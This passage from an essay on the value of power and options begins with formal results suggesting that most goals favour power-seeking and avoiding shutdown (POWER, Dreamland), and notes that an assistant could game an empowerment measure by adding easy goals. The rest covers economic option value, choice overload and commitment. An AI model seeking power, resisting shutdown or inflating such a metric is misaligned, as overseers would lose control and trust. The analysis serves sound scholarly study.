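| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, once we relabel the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose it as the other |

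Inclusion adds options without removing any, as in the earlier proofs, so it makes the agent more likely to choose the stronger position but not certain to. Interiority is a much stronger condition. It lets the agent take its favourite lottery from the weaker position and move a little probability from any outcome to any other. Unless the agent values all outcomes equally, it will prefer some such shift. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money and energy come close to providing interiority, and that survival provides at least inclusion, because an agent that stays alive could (with some idealisation) get the effects of being dead by doing nothing.

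Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither relation will apply very often. Permuted inclusion applies more widely, but it doesn't guarantee that a random agent is more likely to choose the option with more power. Suppose going up leads to a single lottery, with a half chance of outcome 1, a third of outcome 2 and a sixth of outcome 3. Going down offers the same lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 exchanged, and also another that gives outcome 2 a chance of two thirds and each of the others a sixth. Going down gives more power because it offers two lotteries instead of one. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will go up, and an agent with the opposite preference will go down, so a random agent is equally likely to do either. The extra lottery helps only agents who would have gone down anyway. Tarsney restores a strict preference by combining the last two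 rows of his scheme, so that the stronger position surrounds a relabelled copy of the weaker one.

He also proves that no extension of these relations could rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position you can veto an outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In the other you can promote an outcome, which gives it a 25 per cent chance and each of the rest about 8 per cent. Someone who is easy to please values one outcome at 0 and all the others at 1, so the veto is worth 1 to her and the promotion 0.92. Someone who is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and all the others at 0, so the veto is worth 0.11 to her and the promotion 0.25. An agent's choice therefore depends on how easy she is to please, which we can't infer from knowing nothing about which outcomes she likes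 or dislikes.

POWER avoids this result only by assuming a distribution of goals, which lets it give every position a number. If the ten values are drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, the promotion comes out slightly ahead, at 0.568 against 0.545. But the uniform distribution assumes that agents are neither especially easy nor especially hard to please, a question that Tarsney left open. Anyone who quotes a figure for POWER should therefore say which distribution of goals they used.

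The problem largely disappears near the top of the scale. Tarsney calls the ability to bring about any outcome for certain *absolute power*. An agent that has it can get its favourite outcome, so no position could be better by its own standards, however hard it is to please. Expected utility changes only slightly when the available lotteries change slightly, so an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be almost as well placed. If an agent has a good chance of reaching such a position, we can predict that it will be tempted to try without knowing what it wants, unless its prospects are already excellent or it would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. The prediction is much weaker in a crowded world where nobody can hope for such a position and where seeking power may mean giving up a quiet private life.

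A measure of power that leaves out the agent's goal is not enough to predict the outcome, because an agent with absolute power will bring about whatever it values most.

### Dreamland

Thorstad proposes a test for any measure that counts states. It starts with an agent that could be switched off and replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other but can never leave, and in each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside. The theorem about optimal actions then implies that at least as many shuffled goals favour entering Dreamland as favour staying out.

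Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with an awkward choice. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there, but then people worried about a dangerous machine could make it safe by telling it about Dreamland. Or they can reply that any sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same. He has some sympathy for this reply, but he thinks it gives up the kind of argument that made being switched off look unattractive, namely that "off" is only one state.

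The second answer is the right one, and it weakens the defenders' case less than he suggests. A Dreamland of 1,000 states has a POWER of 0.999 if their values are independent draws. If each goal gives them all the same value, its POWER is 0.5, the same as being switched off. Defenders can say that independent draws were a bad description of the goals, and that states should count separately only to the extent that goals distinguish between them. Being switched off and Dreamland then each count as roughly one state. The world outside still contains many, because goals typically concern things like money, whales and green tea, which an agent can affect from outside Dreamland but not from inside. So the conclusion that most agents would rather not be switched off may well still hold.

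But the argument now rests on a claim about goals, which no symmetry in the agent's surroundings can establish. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they give every shuffled version of an agent's values equal weight, although some may be more likely than others to arise. Thorstad presses the point. Suppose an agent values being switched off at 3 and nothing else at more than 2. Most ways of shuffling its values would make it avoid being switched off, but it acts on the values it has. The shuffled values matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them.

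Another way to build in such a claim is to start with a list of goals that a person might plausibly have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a measure of this sort by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham. For each goal, Heitzig and Potham take the probability *C* that the person would attain it if she pursued it, and raise this to a power *ζ* greater than 1. They then add up the results and take the logarithm to base 2. The exponent favours goals she can attain reliably. With *ζ* = 2, four goals that she would each attain half the time give log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, the same as a single goal she is sure to attain. The probabilities come from a model of how she actually behaves, so there is no need to assume that she chooses perfectly.

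The panel for the heating and the door gives the householder 2 bits by this measure, if her list is the four combinations of a warm or cold house and an open or shut door. The decorative panel gives her none, since she can only have the combination the house is already in. Dreamland also gives her none, unless somebody puts particular sheep on the list. The measure's weakness is that someone has to write the list, and an assistant that could influence it might raise its score by adding easy goals.

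### Usefulness by definition

Gallow's warning that some definitions make the usefulness of power a tautology applies to some of these measures more than others. It doesn't apply to empowerment, because the definition of empowerment mentions no goals. The animal with the flash may have plenty of empowerment and get no benefit from it, so if empowerment usually helps real animals, that is an empirical finding rather than a consequence of the definition.

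POWER is much more open to the charge of circularity. It is defined as the average value that an ideal chooser could attain, so saying that a position with more POWER is better on average for such a chooser repeats the definition. The link between that value and the layout of the surroundings is not part of the definition and had to be proved. Because of that link, you can learn something about most goals by noticing that one region on a map of states contains a copy of another, even though the map shows no goals.

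Tarsney makes a similar defence of inclusion and interiority. He points out that Gallow had in mind the ability to pursue an agent's particular ends, whereas these relations refer only to sets of lotteries. He grants that his theorems about them are elementary, but argues that dismissing them as tautologies would mean dismissing most of mathematics too. This seems right, but it is a weaker defence of the theorems' importance. Gallow's phrase "without incurring costs" describes gaining options without losing any, which inclusion guarantees. The substantial question is how often gaining power in the world is like that, and no definition can settle it.

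Turner and colleagues give an example in which the option with more power is worse for most goals. An agent at a fork can enter a region from which it can reach three final states, or a smaller region that leads to only two of those three. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the larger region has a POWER of 3/4 and the smaller one 2/3. But the smaller region is the better choice for two goals out of three, those whose best state can be reached from either region, because the agent would take longer to reach that state through the larger one.

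## What it is worth to keep options open

An agent, like an outsider, may not know what she will want when she has to choose. She may also not know which of her options will turn out well. Good's theorem applies only to free information, but information often takes time to arrive, and she may have to give something up to keep her options open until then. Economists have worked out when this is worth doing, although they have used the phrase "option value" for at least three different quantities.

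### Paying now for something you may never use

In 1964 the American economist Burton Weisbrod imagined a privately owned national park whose admission fees did not cover its costs. Closing the park may be less efficient than it looks, because some people who have never visited would pay something to keep it open in case they want to go one day, and the owner has no way of charging them.

Maier (2012) explains in *Theories of Biodiversity Value* that most economists now call the sum Weisbrod had in mind the *option price*. It is the most a person would pay now, whatever happens later, to make sure the park survives. Her *expected surplus* is what she would pay for the park if she knew which situation she would end up in, averaged over the possible situations by their probability. Option value, in this first sense, is the option price minus the expected surplus.

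The difference can be negative even for someone who dislikes risk, so it can't be treated as an insurance premium, which would always be positive for such a person. Suppose a woman's income next year is equally likely to be 400 or 100. Her satisfaction is the square root of the money she has left, plus 2 if she wants to visit the park and it is still there.

| When she will want to visit | Expected surplus | Option price | Option value |
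|---|---|---|---|
| Only if she is rich | 38 | 25.3 | −12.7 |
| Only if she is poor | 18 | 25.3 | 7.3 |

The option price is the same in both rows because she is buying an even chance of the same 2 units of satisfaction. But someone who dislikes risk would rather pay when she has plenty of money. If she will want the park only when she is poor, a fixed fee moves part of the cost to the case where she is rich. If she will want it only when she is rich, the fee makes her also pay when she is poor and won't use the park.

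Maier quotes the economists Mark Plummer and Richard Hartman, who concluded that option value in this sense "has very little to do with the value of an option". That seems right, because this kind of option value measures how well one way of paying spreads a risk, and the premium more or less disappears when a large enough population shares the risk.

### Waiting before an irreversible step

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, gave a reason for keeping options open that applies even to people who don't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher used the example of a dam in Hells Canyon, on the Oregon-Idaho border. A developer who builds too little now can build more later, but can't undo building too much.

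Suppose a project is equally likely to gain 100 or lose 60, and nobody can undo it once it is built. Building now is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−60) = 20, so a developer will build if she thinks she must choose between now and never. If she could wait to learn whether the project would make a gain, and build only if it would, she could expect 0.5 × 100 = 50. Waiting usually costs something, but if delay reduced every later payoff by 10 per cent, waiting would still be worth 45, more than twice as much as building now.

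Her information may also be unreliable. Suppose she will get a report that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the project is good or bad. Half of all reports will be favourable, and after a favourable one the project is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−60) = 68. After an unfavourable one it is worth −28, so she won't build. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 68 = 30.6. If the report is right with probability *q*, waiting is worth

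0.9 × 0.5 × (100*q* − 60(1 − *q*)) = 72*q* − 27,

which exceeds 20 only if *q* is above 47/72, or about 65 per cent. Below 62.5 per cent the report is worthless, because even an unfavourable one wouldn't put her off.

Twenty years later, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) popularized a related idea, known as *real options*. The book compares an investment opportunity to a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price. A firm that invests uses up its option, and should count the option's value as part of the cost of investing. If the developer will learn the whole truth, she gets a project worth 20 by building now but gives up an opportunity worth 45.

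Fisher later tried to show that the two approaches give the same option value, but they don't. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates them by asking what it is worth to the developer not to build now, under three different assumptions:

- If she must build now or never, not building is worth 0.
- If she can build later but will learn nothing in the meantime, waiting is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. Traeger calls this gain of 18 the *simple option value*.
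- If she will also learn the truth, waiting is worth 45. The further gain of 27 is the *quasi-option value* of Arrow, Fisher and Henry.

Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the value of her best plan when she can wait and learn, minus the value of her best plan when she must build now or never. Here it is 45 − 20 = 25.

| Accuracy of the report | Value of waiting | Simple option value | Quasi-option value | Dixit and Pindyck's option value |
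|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45 | 18 | 27 | 25 |
| 80% | 30.6 | 18 | 12.6 | 10.6 |
| 70% | 23.4 | 18 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| 65% | 19.8 | 18 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 60% | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Confusing these values can lead to a bad decision. If the report is 80 per cent accurate, the quasi-option value is 12.6, and a developer who compared it with the 20 she could get by building now would go ahead. Traeger proves that she should build now only if the project is worth more than the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value, which is 30.6 here, so she should wait. Dixit and Pindyck's figure is easier to use, since she should wait whenever it is positive, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit of waiting comes from learning.

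If the developer will learn the whole truth, waiting gains her 25. She avoids a half chance of losing 60, which is worth 30, but accepts a half chance of getting 90 instead of 100, which reduces her expected payoff by 5. The benefit comes entirely from avoiding the bad outcome. If the possible loss rose to 90, acting now would be worth only 5, while waiting would still be worth 45. If the good outcome paid 200 instead of 100, the gain from waiting would fall to 20, because she would lose more by the delay.

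### When waiting pays

Uncertainty matters only if it could affect what the developer does. If she knew that the project was good, waiting would reduce her payoff from 100 to 90. If the project could pay either 100 or 10, she wouldn't know which she would get, but she should build either way.

Irreversibility is a matter of degree. Maier complains that economists seldom define it, and that most settle for something like "reversal would be extremely costly". In this example, the cost needn't be extreme for waiting to be the better choice. Suppose the developer could build now, learn the truth as soon as she would by waiting, and dismantle a bad project at a total loss of *L*. Building first would be worth 50 − *L*/2, which is better than waiting if *L* is less than 10. With a total loss of 15 she should wait, even though dismantling would spare her most of the damage.

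She also has to learn something, which may not happen just because she waits. Without a report, waiting is worth 18, less than she could get by acting now. Sometimes the only way to learn is to act. Maier finds it baffling that several theorists assume useful information will come from outside research and never from the development itself. Suppose the developer can find out whether the project is good only by building a tenth of it now. That tenth is worth 2 on average, and if it goes well she can build the rest next year, which adds 0.5 × 0.9 × 90 = 40.5. Building a tenth first is therefore worth 42.5, far more than either building everything now or doing nothing. Fisher and another economist, Michael Hanemann, proved that the prospect of learning makes full development now less likely to be the best choice, but they assumed that building teaches nothing and that benefits are proportional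 to how much one builds.

Finally, the developer must be able and willing to act on what she learns. If a rival might take the site while she waits, waiting is worth 45 multiplied by the chance that the site will still be available, so she should build now if that chance is less than four in nine. Waiting is worth 18 if she would build regardless of the report, perhaps because she had already promised someone the contract, and nothing if she would keep commissioning reports forever.

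A larger set of options is therefore worth more to someone who will know more later, but only if she still has the options then and uses what she knows. These conditions are stricter than those in the proof about free options. The proof compares two sets of options at the moment of choice, but the developer has to keep her options until that moment.

### Not knowing what you will want

The developer knows what she wants and is waiting for facts. In 1979 the economist David Kreps considered people who may not yet know what they will want. He imagined someone who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. Someone who knows her tastes will value a menu exactly as much as its best item. If she prefers fish to steak, she won't care whether a restaurant that serves fish also serves steak. But many people who expect to order the fish would rather book a restaurant that serves both.

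Kreps asked when such a preference for flexibility makes sense. He assumed that the person can rank all the menus consistently, and added two conditions:

- Adding items never makes a menu worse.
- If adding certain items to a menu brings no benefit, then adding the same items to a larger menu that contains the first brings no benefit either.

He proved that, for a finite set of items, a ranking meets these conditions if and only if we can find a list of states of mind, and a value *U*(*x*, *s*) for each item *x* in each state of mind *s*, so that she ranks every menu *A* by

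*V*(*A*) = Σₛ (the maximum over *x* in *A* of *U*(*x*, *s*)).

The formula finds the value of her favorite item on the menu in each state of mind, then adds up those values. Suppose fish is worth 6 to her in one state of mind and 2 in another, while steak is worth 1 and 5. A menu with only fish is worth 8, one with only steak is worth 6, and one with both is worth 11. Chicken, worth 5 and 1, would add nothing to any menu that included fish.

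Kreps's formula closely resembles POWER, but Turner and colleagues have to assume a distribution of goals, whereas Kreps infers the goals from the person's own rankings. This seems to avoid the need for someone to choose the list of goals.

The solution is incomplete because very different people can produce the same rankings. An unlikely mood in which she cares a great deal about her dinner can add as much to the total as a likely one in which she hardly cares, so we can't tell from her rankings how likely she thinks each mood is. She may not even be uncertain. Someone who values each menu only by the number of items on it also meets Kreps's conditions, and the formula represents her ranking by giving her one state of mind for every item, in which she wants only that item. Kreps showed that a taste for flexibility can always be *represented* as uncertainty about future tastes, but this doesn't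 establish that uncertainty is the reason for it.

His first condition also assumes that extra options do no harm. That assumption fails for a man who keeps no cigarettes in the house to stop himself smoking, even if he understands his future tastes perfectly well.

### Options that make information less valuable

Information is useless to someone with only one option, but adding further options often doesn't make it more valuable, as Whitmeyer (2026) shows in *Making Information More Valuable*. In one of his examples, a doctor is treating a hand that may have a sprain, a simple break or a break in which the bone has moved out of place. At first she can either do nothing or put the hand in a cast. Then an insurer agrees to cover another treatment. If it is surgery, which is best only when she is confident that the bone has moved, information becomes at least as valuable to her as before.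 If it is gentle exercise, which is better than doing nothing for a break but worse for a sprain, some information loses its value. Exercise is a reasonable compromise when she is unsure whether the hand is broken, so a test that shifts her opinion only slightly would no longer change her choice of treatment.

The same thing can happen to the developer. Suppose she can also choose a cautious version of the project, which earns 60 in good conditions and loses 10 in bad ones, or an ambitious version, which earns 160 in good conditions and loses 200 in bad ones.

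| Her options | Best expected value without information | Expected value if she learns the truth at once | Value of learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build or don't build | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| With the cautious version added | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| With the ambitious version added | 20 | 80 | 60 |

The cautious version helps her if she has to decide in ignorance, so it makes the truth less valuable to her. The ambitious version makes the truth more valuable, because it is useless until she has good evidence. Which version she has also affects how long she should be prepared to wait. With a 10 per cent loss from delay, waiting for the truth gains her 25 if she can only build or not build, 20 if she also has the cautious version, and 52 if she has the ambitious one instead.

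Whitmeyer's general condition concerns *V*(*μ*), the best expected payoff that the agent can get when her beliefs are *μ*. Information is worth the average of *V* over the beliefs she might end up with, minus *V* at her current beliefs. Let *V̂* be the same function after her options change. He proves that the change makes every kind of information at least as valuable as before, whatever she believes at the start, if and only if *V̂* − *V* is convex. A function is convex if its average over several points is never less than its value at their average, which is what the comparison requires. When she gains a single useful option, the condition holds if and only if the new option replaces just one of her old options as the best choice. The ambitious version meets the condition, since it is best only when the chance of good conditions is above 70 per cent, where she would otherwise have chosen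 the ordinary project. The cautious version fails it, since it is best between about 14 and 56 per cent, where it replaces not building at some beliefs and building at others.

Removing options can make information more valuable to some people, but Whitmeyer shows that it never does so for all prior beliefs and all sources of information, apart from trivial cases in which either everything removed or everything left was already inferior. Removing the cautious version, for example, would make learning the truth more valuable to a developer who thinks good and bad conditions are equally likely. But a pessimist who gives the project one chance in ten might see a report that raises this to one in four. She wouldn't build the ordinary project at those odds, but the cautious version would be worth 7.5, so the report is useful to her only if that version is available.

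The developer never does worse with the cautious version than without it, so all of this is consistent with the proof about free options. But it complicates the idea that power and knowledge go together. Someone with a good all-purpose option has less reason to find out what is going on, and she may be less likely to discover an error in her estimate of the odds.

The most flexible option is also not always the best one to take. Chávez and Shachter (2013), in *Decision Flexibility*, measure how "brittle" an act is by how far it falls short, on average, of the best act for each opinion the chooser might come to hold. They treat these opinions as equally likely. By this measure the cautious version is less brittle than the ordinary project. A flexible act is good for someone who knows very little, but a developer who already thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of good conditions should prefer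 the ordinary project, which is worth 52 to her, to the cautious one, which is worth 39.

### Unknown benefits and unknown harms

These calculations assume that the chooser can list what might happen. Chávez and Shachter distinguish questions you could ask a clairvoyant, who will answer any precise question of fact, from questions you haven't thought of yet, for which you would need a psychic. People who want to preserve species often appeal to discoveries that nobody has yet thought to ask about.

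The biologist Daniel Faith has defended this argument for decades. In *Valuation and Appreciation of Biodiversity* (2021), he notes that people in Nepal, New Zealand and the Cape of South Africa independently found the same medicinal use for three related plants, which had inherited the useful feature from a common ancestor. Since we can't know which features will matter next, he recommends keeping as much variety as possible. He measures variety by *phylogenetic diversity*, the total length of the branches that connect a set of species on the evolutionary tree. The IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature, has used this measure as an indicator of how well the world is maintaining its options.

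Maier objects that such arguments count only discoveries that would make a species more valuable, such as finding that it can cure a disease. People might instead find that it can cause a disease, or chemists might learn to make a plant's drug without the plant. Keeping land wild also means giving up things people may never get back, such as the food they could have grown on it. Maier compares the argument to keeping junk in his garage because he is sure to find a use for it if he waits long enough.

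Faith (2018), in *Biodiversity's option value*, replied that option value is linked to a *current* benefit, which variety provides by keeping options open for future generations. Maier (2018), in *Response to "Biodiversity's option value"*, accused him of changing the subject, quoting Faith's earlier statement that option value lies in "potentially providing unanticipated benefits for humans in the future". Maier added that showing many people have worried about losing options proves nothing, since slaveholders worried about losing theirs.

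Maier's argument is stronger. People may well take comfort now in knowing that their grandchildren will have more options, but that comfort is mistaken if the options will do the grandchildren more harm than good. In his later paper, Faith explains that we value variety because we care about future generations. That is a reason to give them things that are good for them, and whether unknown species are good for them is the point in dispute. Faith also argues from experience that since many species have already proved useful, a large stock of them should go on producing useful discoveries. This argument is more promising, but it has to include the unpleasant discoveries too. *Assessing the utility of conserving evolutionary history* notes that some writers on the subject allow for future harms while others assume that there will be only benefits.

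But equally likely harms don't cancel the benefits in the way Maier's objection suggests. Suppose a little-known species is equally likely to turn out to be worth 50 or −50. If we had to live with it either way, its expected value would be 0. If we can wait to find out, and then get rid of it or avoid it if it proves harmful, keeping it is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. If we let it go extinct, we can't bring it back on learning that it would have been useful.

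The argument for preservation therefore depends on how much damage a harmful species does before anyone can stop it. If that damage is *h* and keeping the species costs *k*, preservation is worth 25 − *h*/2 − *k*. For an obscure beetle, *h* is probably small, and the main question is what else people could do with the land. For an animal that carries an unknown virus, *h* could be enormous. Maier's objection is strongest for his example of pandemics, whose losses nobody can reverse afterwards. People eradicated smallpox only after it had killed hundreds of millions.

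Maier also asks how long we should wait. If the information hasn't arrived by the end of the first period, he argues, nothing has changed, so there is no more reason to stop waiting than there was at the beginning. Suppose that each year of delay costs the developer 10 per cent and gives her a probability *λ* of learning the truth. Waiting one more year is worth 0.9 × (50*λ* + 20(1 − *λ*)), which exceeds the 20 she could have at once only if *λ* is above 2/27, or about 7 per cent. Maier is right that if *λ* stays the same, she should go on waiting. But many years without an answer are evidence that *λ* was lower than she thought, and once she puts it below 7 per cent, she should build.

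## Extra options that leave their holder worse off

Waiting cost the developer money, but having the option of a cautious version of the project did her no harm, because she could ignore it if she had no use for it. In *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin challenged the assumption that an unwanted option is harmless. He accepted that you are more likely to find a shirt you like among ten than among two. But he also described a night cashier who would rather not be able to open the safe, and parents facing a decision that earlier parents never had to make.

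An unwanted option can leave people worse off by their own standards even if they don't choose badly. It may tempt them, take effort to deal with, or change how other people treat them. Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, points out that Dworkin only meant to show that more choice is not *necessarily* desirable. One sound example is enough to show that, but it takes much more to show that people would generally do better with less choice.

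### Temptation

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz studied people whose preferences change over time, so that the plan they like best today is not the one they will want to carry out. Such a person may gain by removing some of her later options. The philosopher Jon Elster named a book, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), after the best-known example. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begged to be let go. He had to give up some of his power over the crew as well as his freedom to move, because otherwise he could have ordered them to untie him.

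Some people accept restrictions like this in ordinary life. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), the economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered 710 customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 202 customers opened one.

Strotz's explanation fits people who would otherwise give in. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, also cover people who resist but find it unpleasant. They give every option *x* two values. The first, *u*(*x*), is what *x* is worth to someone who has no alternative to it, and the second, *v*(*x*), is how strongly it tempts her. A menu *A* is then worth

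*U*(*A*) = (the maximum over *x* in *A* of *u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)) − (the maximum over *y* in *A* of *v*(*y*)).

She chooses the option with the highest total of *u* and *v*. Resisting temptation makes her worse off by the difference between the *v* of the most tempting option and the *v* of the one she chooses.

Suppose a salad has a *u* of 4 and a *v* of 0, while a burger has a *u* of 1 and a *v* of 2. A menu with only the salad is worth 4 to her, and one with only the burger is worth 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. If the menu has both, she eats the salad, since its *u* and *v* add up to 4 and the burger's add up to 3, but the menu is worth only 4 − 2 = 2. Adding the burger to the salad menu leaves her lunch unchanged and makes her 2 worse off.

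| How strongly the burger tempts her (*v*) | What she eats | Value of the menu with both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Salad | 4 |
| 1 | Salad | 3 |
| 2 | Salad | 2 |
| 3 | Either | 1 |
| 5 | Burger | 1 |

Once the craving is stronger than 3, she gives in, and increasing it further does no more harm because she has stopped resisting it.

Kreps had assumed that adding items never makes a menu worse. Gul and Pesendorfer replace this with a condition they call *Set Betweenness*: if she likes menu *A* at least as much as menu *B*, then the combined menu is no better than *A* and no worse than *B*. Adding the burger to the salad menu can therefore make it worse, but not worse than a menu with only the burger. Only the most tempting item matters, so adding the burger does no extra damage if the restaurant already serves a pudding she finds harder to resist. Gul and Pesendorfer admit that temptation may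 not always work this way. Several temptations might wear her down more than one would, and the combined menu could then be worse than either of the smaller ones.

Gul and Pesendorfer disagree with Strotz mainly about whether she gains when the burger disappears. In his model, she is in effect two people. The one who plans in the morning wants her to eat salad, and the one who arrives at the restaurant wants a burger. Removing the burger helps the first and hurts the second, so it is never a clear improvement. In their model, her preferences are the same all day, and removing the burger makes her unambiguously better off.

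If she always gives in, both models predict the same choices but different wishes at lunchtime. Strotz's diner is glad the restaurant serves burgers, while Gul and Pesendorfer's diner wishes it didn't, even as she eats one. Both sorts of people seem to exist. Some smokers resent the rules they made for themselves the night before, and others hate having cigarettes in the house even while smoking them. Smokers who hate having cigarettes are worse off with them by any standard they hold. Whether the resentful smokers are worse off depends on whether last night's standard or today's counts.

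### Effort and regret

Even without temptation, a longer menu takes more time to go through. A hypothetical shopper can't tell what a jam is worth to her until she tastes it. Each jam's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the time and effort of each tasting reduce her payoff by 0.02.

| How she chooses | Average result with 6 jams | Average result with 24 jams |
|---|---|---|
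| Tastes every jam and takes the best | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Stops at the first jam worth at least 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

If she insists on tasting every jam, the larger shelf gives her a better one but takes far more effort than the improvement is worth. If she stops when she finds a good one, she does slightly better with the larger shelf. The extra jams make her worse off only if she can't ignore them.

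She might not manage it. The psychologist Barry Schwartz, whose arguments Schmidt reviews, thinks a large choice raises people's expectations, makes them more likely to blame themselves if they are disappointed, and gives them more missed opportunities to regret. For example, a shopper who stops at the sixth jam may keep wondering about the other eighteen.

The best-known evidence comes from a study that the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table at the entrance of an upmarket Californian grocery store, sometimes with 6 exotic jams and sometimes with 24, and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for a dollar off. The larger display attracted 60 per cent of the customers who passed it, and the smaller one attracted 40 per cent. But 31 of the 104 people who stopped at the smaller display bought a jar, compared with only 4 of the 145 who stopped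 at the larger one.

This huge difference doesn't show that anyone was worse off. A customer who leaves without jam still has her money and may not have needed jam. Iyengar and Lepper's experiment with chocolates is more useful here because they asked people how they felt. Those who chose from 30 chocolates enjoyed choosing more than those who chose from 6, but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked at 5.5 out of 7, while those who chose from 6 rated theirs at 6.3. When offered a box of chocolates or money as payment for taking part, 12 per cent of those who had chosen from 30 took the chocolates, compared with 48 per cent of those who had chosen from 6.

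Other researchers have had trouble repeating these results. *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice* (Scheibehenne, 2008) describes three attempts with 850 participants in total, including one with jam in an upmarket German supermarket. None found the effect. The table gives the difference between the small and large selections in standard deviations. A positive number means people bought less or were less satisfied when they had more to choose from.

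| Experiment | Numbers of options compared | Participants | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jam, original | 6 and 24 | 249 | 0.77 |
| Chocolates, original | 6 and 30 | 67 | 0.88 |
| Jam, repeated in Germany | 6 and 24 | 504 | 0.02 |
| Red wine | 3 and 12 | 280 | −0.08 |
| Jelly beans | 6 and 30 | 66 | −0.27 |

*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) then combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. Published results supported choice overload more than unpublished ones did, which suggests that journals had been slightly biased towards it. Scheibehenne told Harford (2009), in *Given the choice, how much choice would you like?*, that another such study would most likely find no effect.

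An average of zero could mean that extra options never matter, or that they help in some settings and do harm in others. The results varied more than chance would explain. Scheibehenne and colleagues' estimates imply a standard deviation of about 0.35 between the true effects in different settings. If those effects follow a bell curve, extra options would do harm of at least 0.2 in about 30 per cent of settings and bring a benefit of at least 0.2 in about 26 per cent. These proportions are rough because much of the variation came from a few extreme results.

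Some of the variation has a sensible explanation. In one experiment with chocolates, people with no clear idea of what they wanted did worse with 16 options than with 4, by 0.72, while people with an ideal chocolate in mind did better with 16, by 0.36. In another, a large selection of pencils did harm when the descriptions covered six features (0.81), but not when they covered only one (−0.12). *Is less always more?* (Jarrett, 2009) reports on further studies by Scheibehenne's team, in which 598 people chose among restaurants, charities or music. Having to justify the choice was the only factor that made a large selection more of a problem.

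In *Choice overload* (2015), Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman combined 99 results from 7,202 participants and put more weight on such conditions. Schmidt reports that they identified four: how hard the task is, how complex the set of options is, how unsure people are of their preferences, and whether they have to choose or are just browsing. After allowing for these, they found that large selections did do harm overall.

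Both meta-analyses found that people who know what they want cope well with long menus. They disagree about the average effect, but that probably matters less, because it depends on which experiments researchers chose to run. Many experiments deliberately used unfamiliar products in the hope of producing overload. The evidence supports the claim that a long list can hurt someone who doesn't know what she wants and can't easily compare the items, but not the broader claim that people in rich countries generally have too many options.

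This evidence is also mostly about shopping, and about how people feel soon afterwards. Schmidt points out that the trouble of choosing may come only once while the benefits continue for years. Someone who spends an afternoon finding jeans that fit can keep buying the same ones, and a slightly better career justifies a lot of agonising. But choosing a career combines several of the conditions that make large selections hard to handle. The choice is unfamiliar, the alternatives are difficult to compare, and the person choosing may well have to justify the decision to their parents.

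Harford defends choice on different grounds. Sellers respond to the options a shopper has, so she can benefit even from one she never uses. She may find it tiresome to choose between two good brands of jam, but each is good partly because she could buy the other.

### Other people's responses

Other people's responses to an option can also harm the person who has it. The economist Thomas Schelling explored this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and the philosopher David Velleman retells some of his examples in *Against the Right to Die*. If a union's members would never approve a pay cut, their leader has a strong position in negotiations, because there is no point in asking him for one. If they authorise him to accept a cut, management may insist on one. He must then accept the cut or call a strike, and both are worse for him than the deal he would have got without the authority.

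In a small game, a ferry company has a route to itself and earns 10. A rival is deciding whether to start a service. If it does, the company can give way, keeping its fares up and sharing the passengers, or fight by cutting fares until both suffer.

| Rival's decision | Company's response | Company gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | None needed | 10 | 0 |
| Enter | Give way | 4 | 3 |
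| Enter | Fight | 1 | −2 |

The company may threaten to fight, but once the rival has entered, the company will give way, because giving way earns it 4 and fighting earns it 1. The rival can work this out, so it enters, and the company gets 4. Suppose instead that the company first signs an unbreakable contract with its passengers to undercut any competitor, so it can no longer give way. The rival expects to lose 2 if it enters, so it stays out. The company then gets 10, which is 6 more than it got when it was free to give way.

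This works only if the rival finds out in time. If the rival enters anyway with probability *r*, perhaps because it hasn't heard about the contract, the company's expected payoff is 10(1 − *r*) + *r*, or 10 − 9*r*. That is better than 4 only if *r* is less than two thirds. If the rival has already bought its boats and committed to the route, signing the contract reduces the company's payoff from 4 to 1.

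The rival's beliefs matter more than the company's abilities. Dworkin's cashier shows this even more clearly. Robbers will target him if they think he can open the safe, because they expect him to do so at gunpoint. He is in even more danger if they think this and are wrong. Being able to open the safe poses no threat to him as long as they are sure he can't. He therefore wants robbers to believe that he can't open it, and the most reliable way to convince them is for it to be true.

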